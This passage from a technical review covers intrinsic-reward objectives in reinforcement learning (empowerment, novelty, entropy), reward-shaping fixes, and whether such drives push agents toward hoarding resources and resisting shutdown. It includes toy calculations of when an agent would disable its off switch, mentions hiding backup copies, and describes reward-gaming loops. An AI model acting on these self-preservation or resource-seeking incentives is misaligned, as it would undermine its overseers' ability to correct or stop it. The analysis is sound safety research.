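| Craftax-Classic, a survival game | Only the agent's inventory | Gather materials and make tools |

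In Craftax-Classic, the decoder looked about 20 steps ahead on average. The agent collected wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. It also killed or dodged zombies and skeletons, and early in training it built shelters out of plants and crafting tables. After a billion steps it reached 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier exploration method that used no task reward.

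Ji and colleagues report that an agent given a reward of 1 for each step it stayed alive learned to survive but not to craft anything complex. So in a world where tools create new possibilities, rewarding an agent for being able to do things led to more varied behaviour than rewarding it for staying alive.

This is the best evidence so far that empowerment can lead an agent to gather resources, but the designers made this more likely by measuring empowerment only over the agent's inventory. Carrying different things was therefore the only kind of result that counted. They left out health, hunger and thirst because full control over those would include the agent's ability to lower its own health. The block-world agents, whose empowerment covered only locations, built bridges and staircases instead. An engineer predicting what an empowered agent will collect should therefore start with what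 its empowerment covers.

Ji and colleagues also found that a higher empowerment estimate doesn't always mean more control. When they replaced their decoder with a more flexible one, the estimates for the ant rose, but the ant explored less and its skills moved it shorter distances. Without some limit on precision, a decoder can learn to distinguish skills by movements too small to matter, so they added noise to the decoder's input in the ant and gripper worlds. In Craftax-Classic, the most successful agent earned more than nine achievements, but its version of the skill reward no longer gave a valid lower bound on empowerment, so the agent was not, strictly speaking, maximising an estimate of it.

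Many of the agents in these experiments eventually stood still, in the middle of an arena, on an island or at the top of a staircase. The agent in the earlier four-room experiment moved between the middle of a room and its food, mainly because it needed to eat. Empowerment alone therefore doesn't necessarily keep an agent moving. It gives an agent a reason to stay able to act, but once the agent is in a good position, acting may only reduce its options.

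### Measuring empowerment without rewarding it

Other recent work uses empowerment as a measurement or a temporary aid. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimates empowerment from recordings of earlier behaviour, before the agent tries anything itself. The agent then uses the estimate to judge where exploring is likely to be worthwhile. Picking up a key can open a new room, for example, while a dead end offers little to discover. The final aim is still to reach a goal somebody else has set, and in simulated tests the estimate helped agents search for such goals.

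Garg and colleagues distinguish between potential empowerment, which is the most an agent could do from its current state, and effective empowerment, which covers only what its present policy does. An untrained person sitting at a piano may have high potential empowerment but low effective empowerment.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured effective empowerment in language-model agents playing text games, browsing the web and using tools. In one game, an agent trapped between immovable boxes could only move between two squares and scored very low. It scored higher with an open route, and higher still when it could push the boxes. Across the tests, agents with more empowerment tended to do better at their tasks.

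This correlation is evidence about the agents' ability but not their motives. The agents were following instructions, and nobody trained them to increase their empowerment. A capable assistant can influence its surroundings in many ways because its tasks require it. To show that an agent values empowerment for its own sake, researchers would need to find it giving up some task reward to gain more empowerment.

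### Whether every ideal agent seeks empowerment

The experiments concern agents whose designers rewarded empowerment. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) makes the much broader argument that an ideal reward-maximising agent also maximises empowerment, and may therefore seek power both as an end in itself and as a means to more reward.

The argument is about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, weighs each by its prior probability and the agent's experience, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It would need unlimited computing power. A variant called Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan.

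The central equation, slightly simplified, is

variational empowerment = I − Σ KL(π\* ‖ ζ)

Here, I is the agent's empowerment, π\* is the optimal policy, and ζ is Self-AIXI's prediction of its own behaviour. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The sum runs over the agent's next few actions. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that ζ approaches π\* as the agent learns, so the sum falls to zero. They call this equivalent to maximising variational empowerment and conclude that the agent seeks states with more control and more options.

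That conclusion doesn't follow, because variational empowerment rises to I when the sum falls to zero, but I need not rise. Suppose the agent's only reward comes from standing in a corner of the grid, where its one-step empowerment is 1.58 bits. If the sum starts at 1 bit, learning raises variational empowerment from 0.58 to 1.58 bits, the maximum in that corner. The agent could have 2.32 bits by walking into the open, but it has no reason to do so because it would lose its reward.

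An even simpler counterexample is an agent that is rewarded only for switching itself off. The optimal policy is to press the switch, and Self-AIXI can learn to predict this perfectly. The sum is then zero, and so is the agent's empowerment once it is off. The equation therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that expands its options from one that gives them all up.

Ji and colleagues keep these steps separate. They prove that training a decoder makes the lower bound exact for a given set of skills. They have to improve the skills to increase the information itself, and they train another policy with empowerment as its reward to reach states with more empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi's argument has a counterpart only to the first step.

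Even that counterpart is doubtful. Mohamed and Rezende's decoder infers actions from their results, but the ζ that Hayashi and Takahashi put in its place predicts each action from what came before it. An agent that always presses the same button can predict its own actions perfectly, even if the button does nothing.

The term that is supposed to represent empowerment is also optional. Hayashi and Takahashi give it a weight, λ, and note that setting λ to zero recovers the original Self-AIXI. They start from an earlier proof that Self-AIXI eventually earns as much reward as the optimal policy. But two policies can earn the same reward through different actions, so equal reward doesn't guarantee that the divergence between them disappears.

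Hayashi and Takahashi also give an example without equations. An agent must choose between a region with many possible actions and one with few, and both give the same short-term reward. They say an agent that seeks empowerment prefers the first because it offers more potential for discovering valuable strategies. But if those strategies are valuable because they bring more reward later, the agent wants control as a means to reward, which is the familiar explanation. If it wants control even when no future reward depends on it, somebody must have added empowerment to its goals.

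The paper has no experiments, and Hayashi and Takahashi describe their results as mainly conceptual. One useful test would be to offer agents a small, certain reward for entering a room with fewer options, in a world where extra options could never bring more reward. An agent with a large enough empowerment bonus should refuse, while an ordinary reward-maximiser should accept. If Hayashi and Takahashi were right about ideal agents, the ordinary reward-maximiser should also start to refuse as it got closer to the optimal policy. But the optimal policy in such a world takes the reward by definition.

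## How a bonus for activity interferes with finishing a task

Designers rarely train an agent on novelty or empowerment alone. They usually add the bonus to a task reward, so that at each step the agent receives

r = r_task + λ r_bonus

where λ (lambda) sets the weight of the bonus. The agent then learns the policy with the highest return from the sum, which may not be the best policy for the task.

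Suppose a maze has two corridors. The left one leads to a task reward of 10 and contains nothing new, so it earns no bonus. The right one leads to a task reward of 4, but the bonuses along it add up to 8. If the bonus weight λ is 0.5, the right corridor is worth 4 + 4 = 8 and the agent goes left, but if λ is 1, it is worth 12 and the agent goes right. In general, the agent prefers a policy that is worse at the task whenever λ times the extra bonus exceeds the task reward lost. Here that happens when 8λ > 6, or λ > 0.75.

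*Goal Hijacking*, a blog post about intrinsic rewards, makes the same comparison for a task that ends when the agent reaches its goal. The agent may then have to weigh a single reward for finishing against an endless stream of bonuses, as with per-step rewards.

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) points out that the best value of λ, the weight on the bonus, differs between tasks and can change during training. A bonus that helps an agent find its first task reward may later distract it from collecting more.

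### Bonuses that cancel out

Even a bonus for making progress can keep an agent from reaching its goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gets 100 points at the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the pair earns 1 point. Without discounting, going back and forth forever then earns more than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm saw something similar in 1998, when they rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

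Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as its closeness to the goal. The bonus for moving from s to the next state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

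[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After N steps, only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the agent never stops and the potentials stay within fixed limits, the first term shrinks to zero. Every policy's return then changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started, so the best policy doesn't change.

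For example, suppose an agent walks around a loop of three rooms whose potentials are 0, 3 and 5. The table compares its potential-based bonus (with γ = 1) to the visit-count bonus of 1/√n.

| Move | Potential-based bonus | Novelty bonus on the first lap |
|---|---|---|
| Room A to room B | 3 − 0 = 3 | 1 |
| Room B to room C | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 |
| Room C back to room A | 0 − 5 = −5 | 0.71 |
| Whole lap | 0 | 2.71 |

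Ng and colleagues also proved that if a designer knows nothing about the task, only a bonus that is a difference of potentials is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several learning algorithms, an agent with a potential-based bonus learns exactly as it would with no bonus and different initial estimates of how good each action is. This helps explain why these bonuses are safe, because the potential works like a first guess that experience can correct.

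### The potential at the end of an episode

When an episode can end, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) no longer disappears, and the agent's actions affect when and where the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. The first has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no task reward but a potential of 1,000. From a state with a potential of 0, and with γ = 0.99, the first exit yields 100 + 9.9 = 109.9 and the second yields 990.

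The solution is to set the potential to zero whenever an episode ends, including when time runs out. A positive potential at the end gives the agent an extra reward for stopping, while a negative one adds a penalty. Discounting shrinks that penalty the longer the agent waits, which gives it a reason to delay.

This condition also shows how to repair a per-step reward. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.1 per step is the same as a potential-based bonus in which every state has a potential of −10, because 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1. If the end has a potential of 0, the last step must give a bonus of 0 + 10 = 10. Without this final bonus, the per-step reward made the agent avoid finishing for a reward of 5. With it, the agent gets 15 for finishing now, 0.1 + 0.99 × 15 = 14.95 for waiting one step, and 10 for never finishing, so it finishes at once, as it would with no bonus.

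### Turning curiosity into a potential

Ordinary novelty bonuses aren't potential-based, because they never subtract reward and they depend on the agent's whole history, while Φ depends only on its current state. Entropy bonuses aren't potential-based either, because they keep rewarding a robot that presses useless buttons at random. A potential-based bonus with γ = 1 would give that robot nothing, since its state never changes.

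*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) handles the problem of history by including everything the agent has observed so far in its state. A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) is a mathematical description of learning that does this. A potential φ(h) can then depend on the history h, and therefore on what the agent has learned. The bonus at step t is γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁).

Lidayan and colleagues prove that such a bonus eventually becomes harmless in ordinary training if φ never falls and has an upper limit. For any margin, such as 0.01, φ eventually has less than that amount left to rise, so no policy can gain more than that by raising it. The best policy for the combined reward then scores within 0.01 of the best policy for the task.

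One experiment tested this with 100 levers, one of which paid 10 points per pull. The potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried. A bonus based on this potential made the agent try more levers, and the agent still learned to pull the right one every time. An agent with an entropy bonus kept switching between the right lever and others, because varying its pulls earned more in total, including the bonus, than collecting 10 points each time.

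To convert curiosity, Lidayan and colleagues split it into two parts:

- The attraction of strange places becomes an ordinary potential, equal to the error that a fixed model makes about each place.
- The value of learning becomes a potential over the agent's history, equal to the best accuracy its own model has reached so far on a fixed set of test cases.

The designer can update the fixed model and the test cases between rounds of training, but not during an episode.

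This removes the reward for watching a noisy television. Suppose the fixed model's error is 7.07 at the television and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.99. The agent receives about 7 when it arrives, loses about 0.07 for each step it stays, and loses 7.07 when it leaves. After discounting, these rewards sum to exactly zero, however long the agent stays. An ordinary prediction-error bonus would give the agent 7.07 at every step. Watching random pixels also can't keep raising the accuracy of the agent's model on the test cases.

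Choosing a good potential takes judgement. Lidayan and colleagues also trained agents to drive a car out of a valley. The car loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, and has to build up speed by first driving up the opposite slope. When they rewarded distance from the bottom of the valley, the agent learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using the current distance as a potential prevented this but didn't help the agent learn, possibly because the agent lost reward whenever the car rolled back. Using the greatest distance reached so far, smoothed over time, helped the agent learn to reach the goal sooner.

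### Taking the bonus back later

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) proposed a simpler conversion. The agent receives its bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, when the program subtracts the total, adjusted for discounting. The bonuses then add up to zero whatever the agent does. The long delay makes it hard for the agent to discover this, so the bonus can still encourage it to explore. The proof doesn't cover most empowerment bonuses, because they depend on what the agent does later.

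The method worked in two small gridworlds, but long episodes can require very large penalties. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step requires a penalty of about 23,000 on the thousandth step. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that agents trained this way never scored a point in Montezuma's Revenge. The method's guarantee about the best policy is of little use if the agent can't learn that policy. Subtracting each bonus one step after it was given worked better, but still not as well as leaving the novelty bonus uncorrected.

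Their own method keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonus. It changes the bonus only where the bonus would otherwise make an action that is worse for the task look better, or one that is better look worse. The most successful version introduced these corrections gradually, because the estimates are poor early in training. Over 20 runs, it scored significantly higher than the plain novelty bonus. However, the guarantee depends on accurate estimates, which are hardest to get in the large environments where a bonus is most useful.

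### Exploration bonuses across Atari games

Montezuma's Revenge is a common test for exploration bonuses, but success there is weak evidence of success in other games. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) gave the same learning algorithm different bonuses and trained each version for 200 million frames. They tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge and used the same settings in other games. They compared these agents with one that had no bonus and chose some of its actions at random.

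| Games | Result |
|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | Agents with bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points, and one using estimated visit counts reached 5,000; random exploration did poorly |
| Five other games considered hard to explore | No visible advantage over random exploration, which did clearly better in Gravitar |
| Four games considered easy to explore | The count bonus did worse in all but Seaquest; distillation and Pathak's curiosity method roughly matched random exploration |

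These results may understate what bonuses can do. Taïga and colleagues used random network distillation without some of the techniques that had contributed to its original success, and they trained their agents for much less time than its inventors had. Tuning the settings for each game might also have helped, although a bonus that needs this is much less useful. A longer version of the study, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), extended the tests to the whole Atari collection and warned that good results on a single game had obscured the field's progress.

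Chen and colleagues later addressed this problem by adjusting the bonus's weight automatically. They trained one policy on the task reward alone and another on the combined reward. When the combined policy earned less task reward than the task-only policy, the method gave the task reward more weight. It did about as well as an agent with the novelty bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, where the bonus helped, and about as well as an agent without it in James Bond, where the bonus hurt. The researchers report consistent gains across 61 Atari games, so some of the earlier failures probably came from using one fixed weight everywhere.

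In 2025, Forbes and colleagues went back to testing only on Montezuma's Revenge, which is a poor test of whether a bonus makes an agent delay finishing a task. They note that the game's points are always positive, so longer episodes tend to score more. Prolonging an episode therefore does less harm there than in a task where the agent should reach a goal quickly.

### Fading, separating and capping

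The simplest remedy is to reduce λ to zero during training. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a weight that can shrink this way and warns that a persistent bonus may pull the trained policy away from the best one. But designers have to guess how quickly to reduce λ. Forbes and colleagues reduced the bonus to zero by the middle of training in Montezuma's Revenge. The agents did well at first, then got rapidly worse as the bonus approached zero, and never recovered.

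Fading out the bonus has two other drawbacks. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that the agent's estimates of how good each action is still include bonuses from earlier in training, so changing λ doesn't immediately remove their influence. According to *Never Give Up*, once a place has lost its novelty, the agent has no encouragement to return, even if there is more to learn beyond it. How fast a reward can change before it destabilises learning is still an open question, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), which reviews twelve families of methods.

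Another option is to train separate policies for exploring and for the task, as Keller and colleagues did, and deploy only the task policy. The designer then doesn't have to choose when to remove the bonus. However, this requires extra computation and may create a mismatch in the data, because the task policy learns partly from situations that the exploring policy visited. The method of Chen and colleagues assumes that the two policies are similar enough for one to learn from the other's experience. That assumption would fail if the exploring policy visited situations far from any that are relevant to the task.

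A designer can also cap the bonus at each step. With γ = 0.99 and a weighted bonus of at most 0.04 per step, all future bonuses add up to at most 4 after discounting, so an agent that can finish at once for a task reward of 5 does so. But the same cap weakens exploration when the agent needs it. If the agent has found a room that gives a task reward of 0.05 per step, a bonus of 0.04 won't make it leave to look for something better.

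*Goal Hijacking* recommends novelty bonuses that shrink with each visit so that their total stays finite, but this is hard to achieve. The usual bonus, 1/√n for the nth visit to a room, grows without limit when summed without discounting. It adds up to about 199 over 10,000 visits to one room and about 1,999 over a million. A bonus of 1/n² would never add up to more than about 1.64 per room, but the total could still grow without limit in a world with endless new rooms.

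Paying a bonus only once for each milestone limits the damage if the number of milestones is also limited. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that one-time bonuses don't accumulate in the way that can make an agent favor longer episodes or delayed endings, but they can still change which route it prefers. With γ = 0.99, for example, a ten-step detour lowers the present value of a finish worth 5 by about 0.48. A one-time bonus of 1 along the detour outweighs that loss, so the agent takes the detour, but after collecting the bonus it has no reason to delay finishing.

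## Whether these drives lead to resource gathering and resistance to shutdown

The main safety worry about activity-maintaining objectives is that they could lead an agent to gather resources and resist shutdown. The argument has four premises:

1. The objective rewards the agent only while it can act.
2. Shutdown therefore ends the reward.
3. Resources such as energy, money and computing power prolong or widen the agent's ability to act.
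4. The agent can foresee this and do something about it.

If all four premises are true, the agent has a reason to collect resources and to stop people from switching it off. But each premise is false for some objectives or agents, and even when all four are true, the reason may be weak.

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with ordinary goals would also tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help them achieve almost any goal. Researchers call this better-known idea instrumental convergence.

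### Power as a means to other goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into theorems. Suppose an agent must settle permanently in one of three states: room A, room B or off. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways, and off gets the highest reward in two of them. In the other four, the best policy avoids shutdown. With 99 rooms, off would be the best state in one assignment out of 100. The agents in this result care only about their long-run average reward, so the route to the final state doesn't matter.

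Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the best reward an agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a switched-off agent has a power of 1/2, because it can only get the reward for being off. An agent that can choose between two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

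Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, found similar tendencies in agents that don't choose optimally. Their result requires only that changing an agent's goal can redirect it from death to other outcomes. In their Pac-Man example, the player can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Most possible goals lead the player to stay alive, because two of the three outcomes require it.

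These theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that the best policies would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Agents also don't always take the more powerful option. In an example from Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the second is better for two-thirds of randomly chosen reward functions.

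*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses a more general model that allows any goal about final outcomes. In this model, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes. An agent with a randomly chosen goal is more likely to choose one option over another if the first keeps open everything the second does and more. Practically every agent takes an option that widens the range in every direction, as money might. Survival gives an agent a wider range than death, because a dead agent can bring about only one set of probabilities, and a living agent could probably get the same set by doing nothing.

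But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that in such cases no measure of power can predict every choice without more information about the agent's goal. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

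| Agent | Value of ruling one outcome out | Value of making one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants protection from a disaster, and the second wants help in reaching a rare success.

### What changes when activity is the goal

With an activity-maintaining objective, we know more about the goal, so we don't need to count reward functions. An agent with a fixed reward per step values every outcome in which it keeps running equally and dislikes only being off, so it resembles the first agent in the table and would choose to rule out shutdown. In the example with two rooms, this agent is certain to avoid shutdown, rather than avoiding it in four cases out of six.

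The theorems of Turner and colleagues don't cover every activity-maintaining objective, because they assume that reward depends only on the current state. A novelty bonus also depends on the agent's past, and an entropy bonus depends on how the agent chooses its actions. For these objectives, we have to check the four premises directly.

An agent with an ordinary task can finish it. Suppose one robot will get a reward of 10 for delivering coffee 20 steps from now, while another gets 0.1 at every step while it is running. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the coffee robot would lose about 8.2 in discounted reward if it were shut down immediately, and the other robot would lose 10. Once the coffee has been delivered, the first robot has no reward left to lose. The second would still lose 10, whatever tasks it had completed, because its reward doesn't depend on them.

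The second robot also has less reason to hurry. Suppose each robot could first spend 50 steps disabling its off switch. The delay would reduce the present value of the coffee by about 39%, so the coffee robot would do this only if it otherwise had more than a 39% chance of being switched off before the delivery. The second robot receives its usual reward during those 50 steps, so it loses no reward by disabling the switch first.

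Agents with ordinary goals also tend to use up their power in pursuing those goals. A robot whose goal is to get coffee gives up money for it, and a traveller at a crossroads gives up the other roads by taking one. But an agent rewarded for empowerment loses reward when it uses up an option, so it has a reason to keep what it has gathered.

Under the maximum occupancy principle, staying alive is only a means to varied behaviour. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that their agent might prefer a region with reliable food to one with more actions to choose from. But it would not value a long life in which it could do only one thing.

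### When shutdown costs the agent nothing

A penalty for standing idle gives an agent no reward to lose by being shut down, because the most it can earn under the penalty while running is 0, the same as when it is off. If the agent sometimes has to stand still, it has a slight incentive to be shut down.

Relative entropy also removes the incentive if the default policy chooses only among the available actions, as at the junction with the off switch.

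If a novelty bonus fades, so does the agent's incentive to resist shutdown. In the earlier example of an agent touring 100 rooms, the future bonuses are worth about 10 after 10,000 steps but only about 1 after a million. But new territory would restore the bonus, so the agent also has a reason to gather anything that would take it somewhere new, such as a key or fuel for a longer trip.

### How much is enough

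An agent that no task can satisfy won't necessarily gather resources without limit. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 0.1 per step, uses one unit of energy per step and can store as much energy as it likes. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the first 100 units are worth 6.34, the next 100 are worth 2.32, and the 100 after that are worth 0.85. By the time it has 1,000 units, another 100 are worth less than 0.0003. Any small drawback to gathering more, such as a slight risk of falling, would then be enough to make it stop.

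The result depends heavily on how much the agent discounts the future. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, the first 100 units are worth 9.5, and another 100 are worth 3.5 when the agent already has 1,000. Without discounting, every unit is worth the same.

Resources that give an agent more options affect its reward differently from those that only keep it running. An agent rewarded for the entropy of its actions earns up to ln n per step when it has n actions available. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, going from two actions to four adds up to about 69 to its total discounted reward, and so does going from 1,000 to 2,000. Going from 1,000 to 1,002 adds only about 0.2. The agent can always gain from more options, but it needs to double them each time to gain the same amount. Empowerment is also logarithmic, so the same pattern applies when an agent's plans have predictable results.

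An agent can satisfy some of these drives with very few resources. If it is rewarded for unpredictable actions, it needs only a few buttons to press at random, even if the buttons do nothing. If it is rewarded for unpredictable results, a machine that flips coins may be enough. In both cases, the agent would still benefit from more buttons or coins if it could get them easily.

Even a cheap supply needs protection. An agent that can live on random button presses still needs electricity and still loses its reward at shutdown. The value of protection also levels off, as the robot with 0.1 per step shows:

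| Risk of shutdown at each step | Value of continuing (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.03 |
| 0.1% | 9.10 |
| 0.01% | 9.90 |
| None | 10 |

Reducing the risk from 1% to 0.1% is worth about 4, while removing the last 0.01% is worth only 0.1. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, eliminating the 1% risk raises the value only from about 0.92 to 1. So a far-sighted agent has a much stronger incentive to make itself safe.

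### Whether resistance is worth the risk

Whether an agent tries to disable its off switch can depend on when it otherwise expects to be shut down. Suppose success would let it run forever, which is worth 10, and failure would turn it off immediately, which is worth 0. If it otherwise expects a 0.1% risk of shutdown at each step, leaving the switch alone is worth 9.1, so it tries only if its chance of success is above 91%. If it knows that shutdown will come in ten steps, leaving the switch alone is worth only 0.96, so it tries whenever its chance of success is above about 10%.

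This fits Tarsney's conclusion that an agent has less reason to seek power when its prospects are already good or when seeking power would require large sacrifices. He expects instrumental convergence to predict behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly complete control over outcomes. It may predict little in a world with many competing agents, where none can hope for that much power.

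Gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza whose members would all accept any topping anyone suggested. Each person has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. An agent that flips coins likewise doesn't stop other people from flipping coins. But electricity and computing time are limited, and an off switch creates a direct conflict because an agent can't be certain of staying on while its operators can turn it off.

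### Whether the agent acts on the incentive

In many of the small experiments with entropy and empowerment, the agents knew the rules of their world, so they could foresee starvation or lava. An agent that learns by trial and error is not given these rules, so if shutdown never occurs during training, it may never learn that shutdown exists or can be prevented.

A trained policy may not pursue the reward it was trained on. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge this, as does Thorstad in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). A robot trained with a survival bonus might learn only to keep its balance. It would then resist a push but have no reason to disable its off switch.

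An agent can hoard resources without having an objective to stay active. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent trained to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. It gathered far more keys than its task required, although nobody had rewarded it for staying active or having options. Researchers who see an agent hoarding therefore can't assume that an activity-maintaining objective is the cause. They would need to compare it with an agent that had the same training without that objective.

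### Criticism of the power-seeking theorems

Thorstad argues that the theorems don't support the strongest warnings about AI. He distinguishes between three claims:

- Some things, such as money, would help many agents achieve their goals.
- Many agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Many agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if successful, they would permanently disempower humanity.

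Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He thinks that arguments about catastrophe need the third claim and that the theorems don't establish it.

Thorstad's objection to counting reward functions mostly doesn't apply to activity-maintaining objectives. In his example, he can help an old woman across the street or rob her. Someone could swap the values he gives to these outcomes, but that possibility tells us little about what he will do, or even about what he might easily have become. Similarly, a designer may have good reasons for choosing a goal that makes an agent accept shutdown, no matter how many other goals would make it resist. With a survival or empowerment bonus, though, the designer deliberately rewarded staying on or having options, so we aren't reasoning from goals the agent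 might have had. We still don't know whether the trained agent adopted that goal.

An agent rewarded for each step it survives could avoid shutdown without seizing resources, for example by hiding a backup copy, making itself useful or staying out of trouble. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's point that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. This would be a reason for an agent rewarded for having options or for unpredictable results to leave people alone, but not for one rewarded only for surviving each step.

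Another objection is that designers could easily prevent the problem. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between freely but never leave. Counting states now implies that most agents would choose Dreamland. A defender of the theorems could reply that a sophisticated agent would treat all these states as much the same. But then the fact that shutdown is only a single state is also little evidence about whether an agent will avoid it.

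Dreamland might work for some activity-maintaining objectives. Suppose an agent rewarded for unpredictable actions can enter either Dreamland, where it always has ten choices, or a room where it always has four. With γ = 0.9, it is about 3,800 times as likely to choose Dreamland. The choices there are pointless, but the agent's reward doesn't depend on their having a purpose. An agent rewarded for each step would be indifferent between equally safe places. A curious agent would be harder to keep satisfied, because it would eventually learn everything about Dreamland. In every case the machine has to keep running, so Dreamland gives the agent a harmless way to stay active but doesn't make it accept shutdown.

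Thorstad's argument about competing values depends on how much of the agent's goal the drive makes up. He points out that language models show considerable moral understanding. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent would act. Still, if an agent does value people's welfare, that value might outweigh a small activity bonus. An agent with only an entropy or empowerment objective has no other values that could outweigh the drive.

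### What agents with each drive did

The experiments provide some evidence for the argument, but few of them tested whether resource gathering would stop. A possible exception is Entropica, a program that tries to maximise its "future freedom of action". *A new equation for intelligence*, a talk by Wissner-Gross (2013), included a demonstration of Entropica trading a simulated stock. It bought low and sold high, and the assets it managed grew exponentially.

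| Drive | Resource gathered | Ending avoided | Whether gathering stopped at "enough" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per step survived | Food, but nothing complex in a crafting game | Yes | Unclear, because energy storage had a limit |
| Penalty for idling | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Novelty bonus | Not tested | Often, when death led back to familiar places, but some agents sought danger | Not tested |
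| Entropy of actions | Food | Yes, but some agents accepted more danger than others | Yes, but energy storage had a limit |
| Relative entropy | Not enough food to survive | No | Not applicable |
| Empowerment over locations | Blocks for stairs, bridges and shelters | Yes | Often, but the agent could carry only one block |
| Empowerment over the inventory | Wood, saplings and tools | Partly, by fighting or dodging enemies and building shelters | Unknown |
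| Future freedom of action (Entropica) | Simulated money | Unknown | No sign that it stopped, and no stated limit |

The contrast between absolute and relative entropy most clearly supports the argument's first two premises. Both agents lived in a world with food and could act unpredictably, but only the agent that would lose reward by dying kept itself fed.

The best evidence on whether these agents ever have "enough" resources comes from Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, whose entropy agent could store up to 30 units of energy. With 15 units or fewer, it concentrated on reaching food. Above that level, its actions became more varied and it moved around more. The active inference agent's actions also became more varied as its energy increased, so this pattern isn't unique to an entropy objective.

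The entropy agent may have turned from food to other things because it had enough, or because it had run out of space. Each meal provided 15 units, so an agent with more than 16 units wasted part of every meal, and the change in behaviour came at almost the same level. An experiment with unlimited storage could distinguish between the two explanations. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in these tests, the earlier calculation suggests that even with unlimited storage the agent would lose interest in food after storing a few hundred units.

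Entropica is the only case in the table in which a resource clearly had no stated limit. Its behaviour is consistent with an objective that depends on the logarithm of the number of options. If the number of options is proportional to the amount of money, each doubling of the money brings the same gain, so the program has no natural stopping point. But the talk is a demonstration rather than a controlled experiment, so it doesn't establish how long the growth would have continued, or whether the program would have kept trading at the expense of another way to preserve its options.

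None of the experiments in the table tested whether an agent would resist a person trying to switch it off. The agents avoided starvation, lava, predators and returning to familiar parts of a game. An agent would have the same reason to avoid shutdown if it understood shutdown as another way to lose its reward, but not if it had learned only to stay away from lava.

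## What language-model agents do when they are kept running without a task

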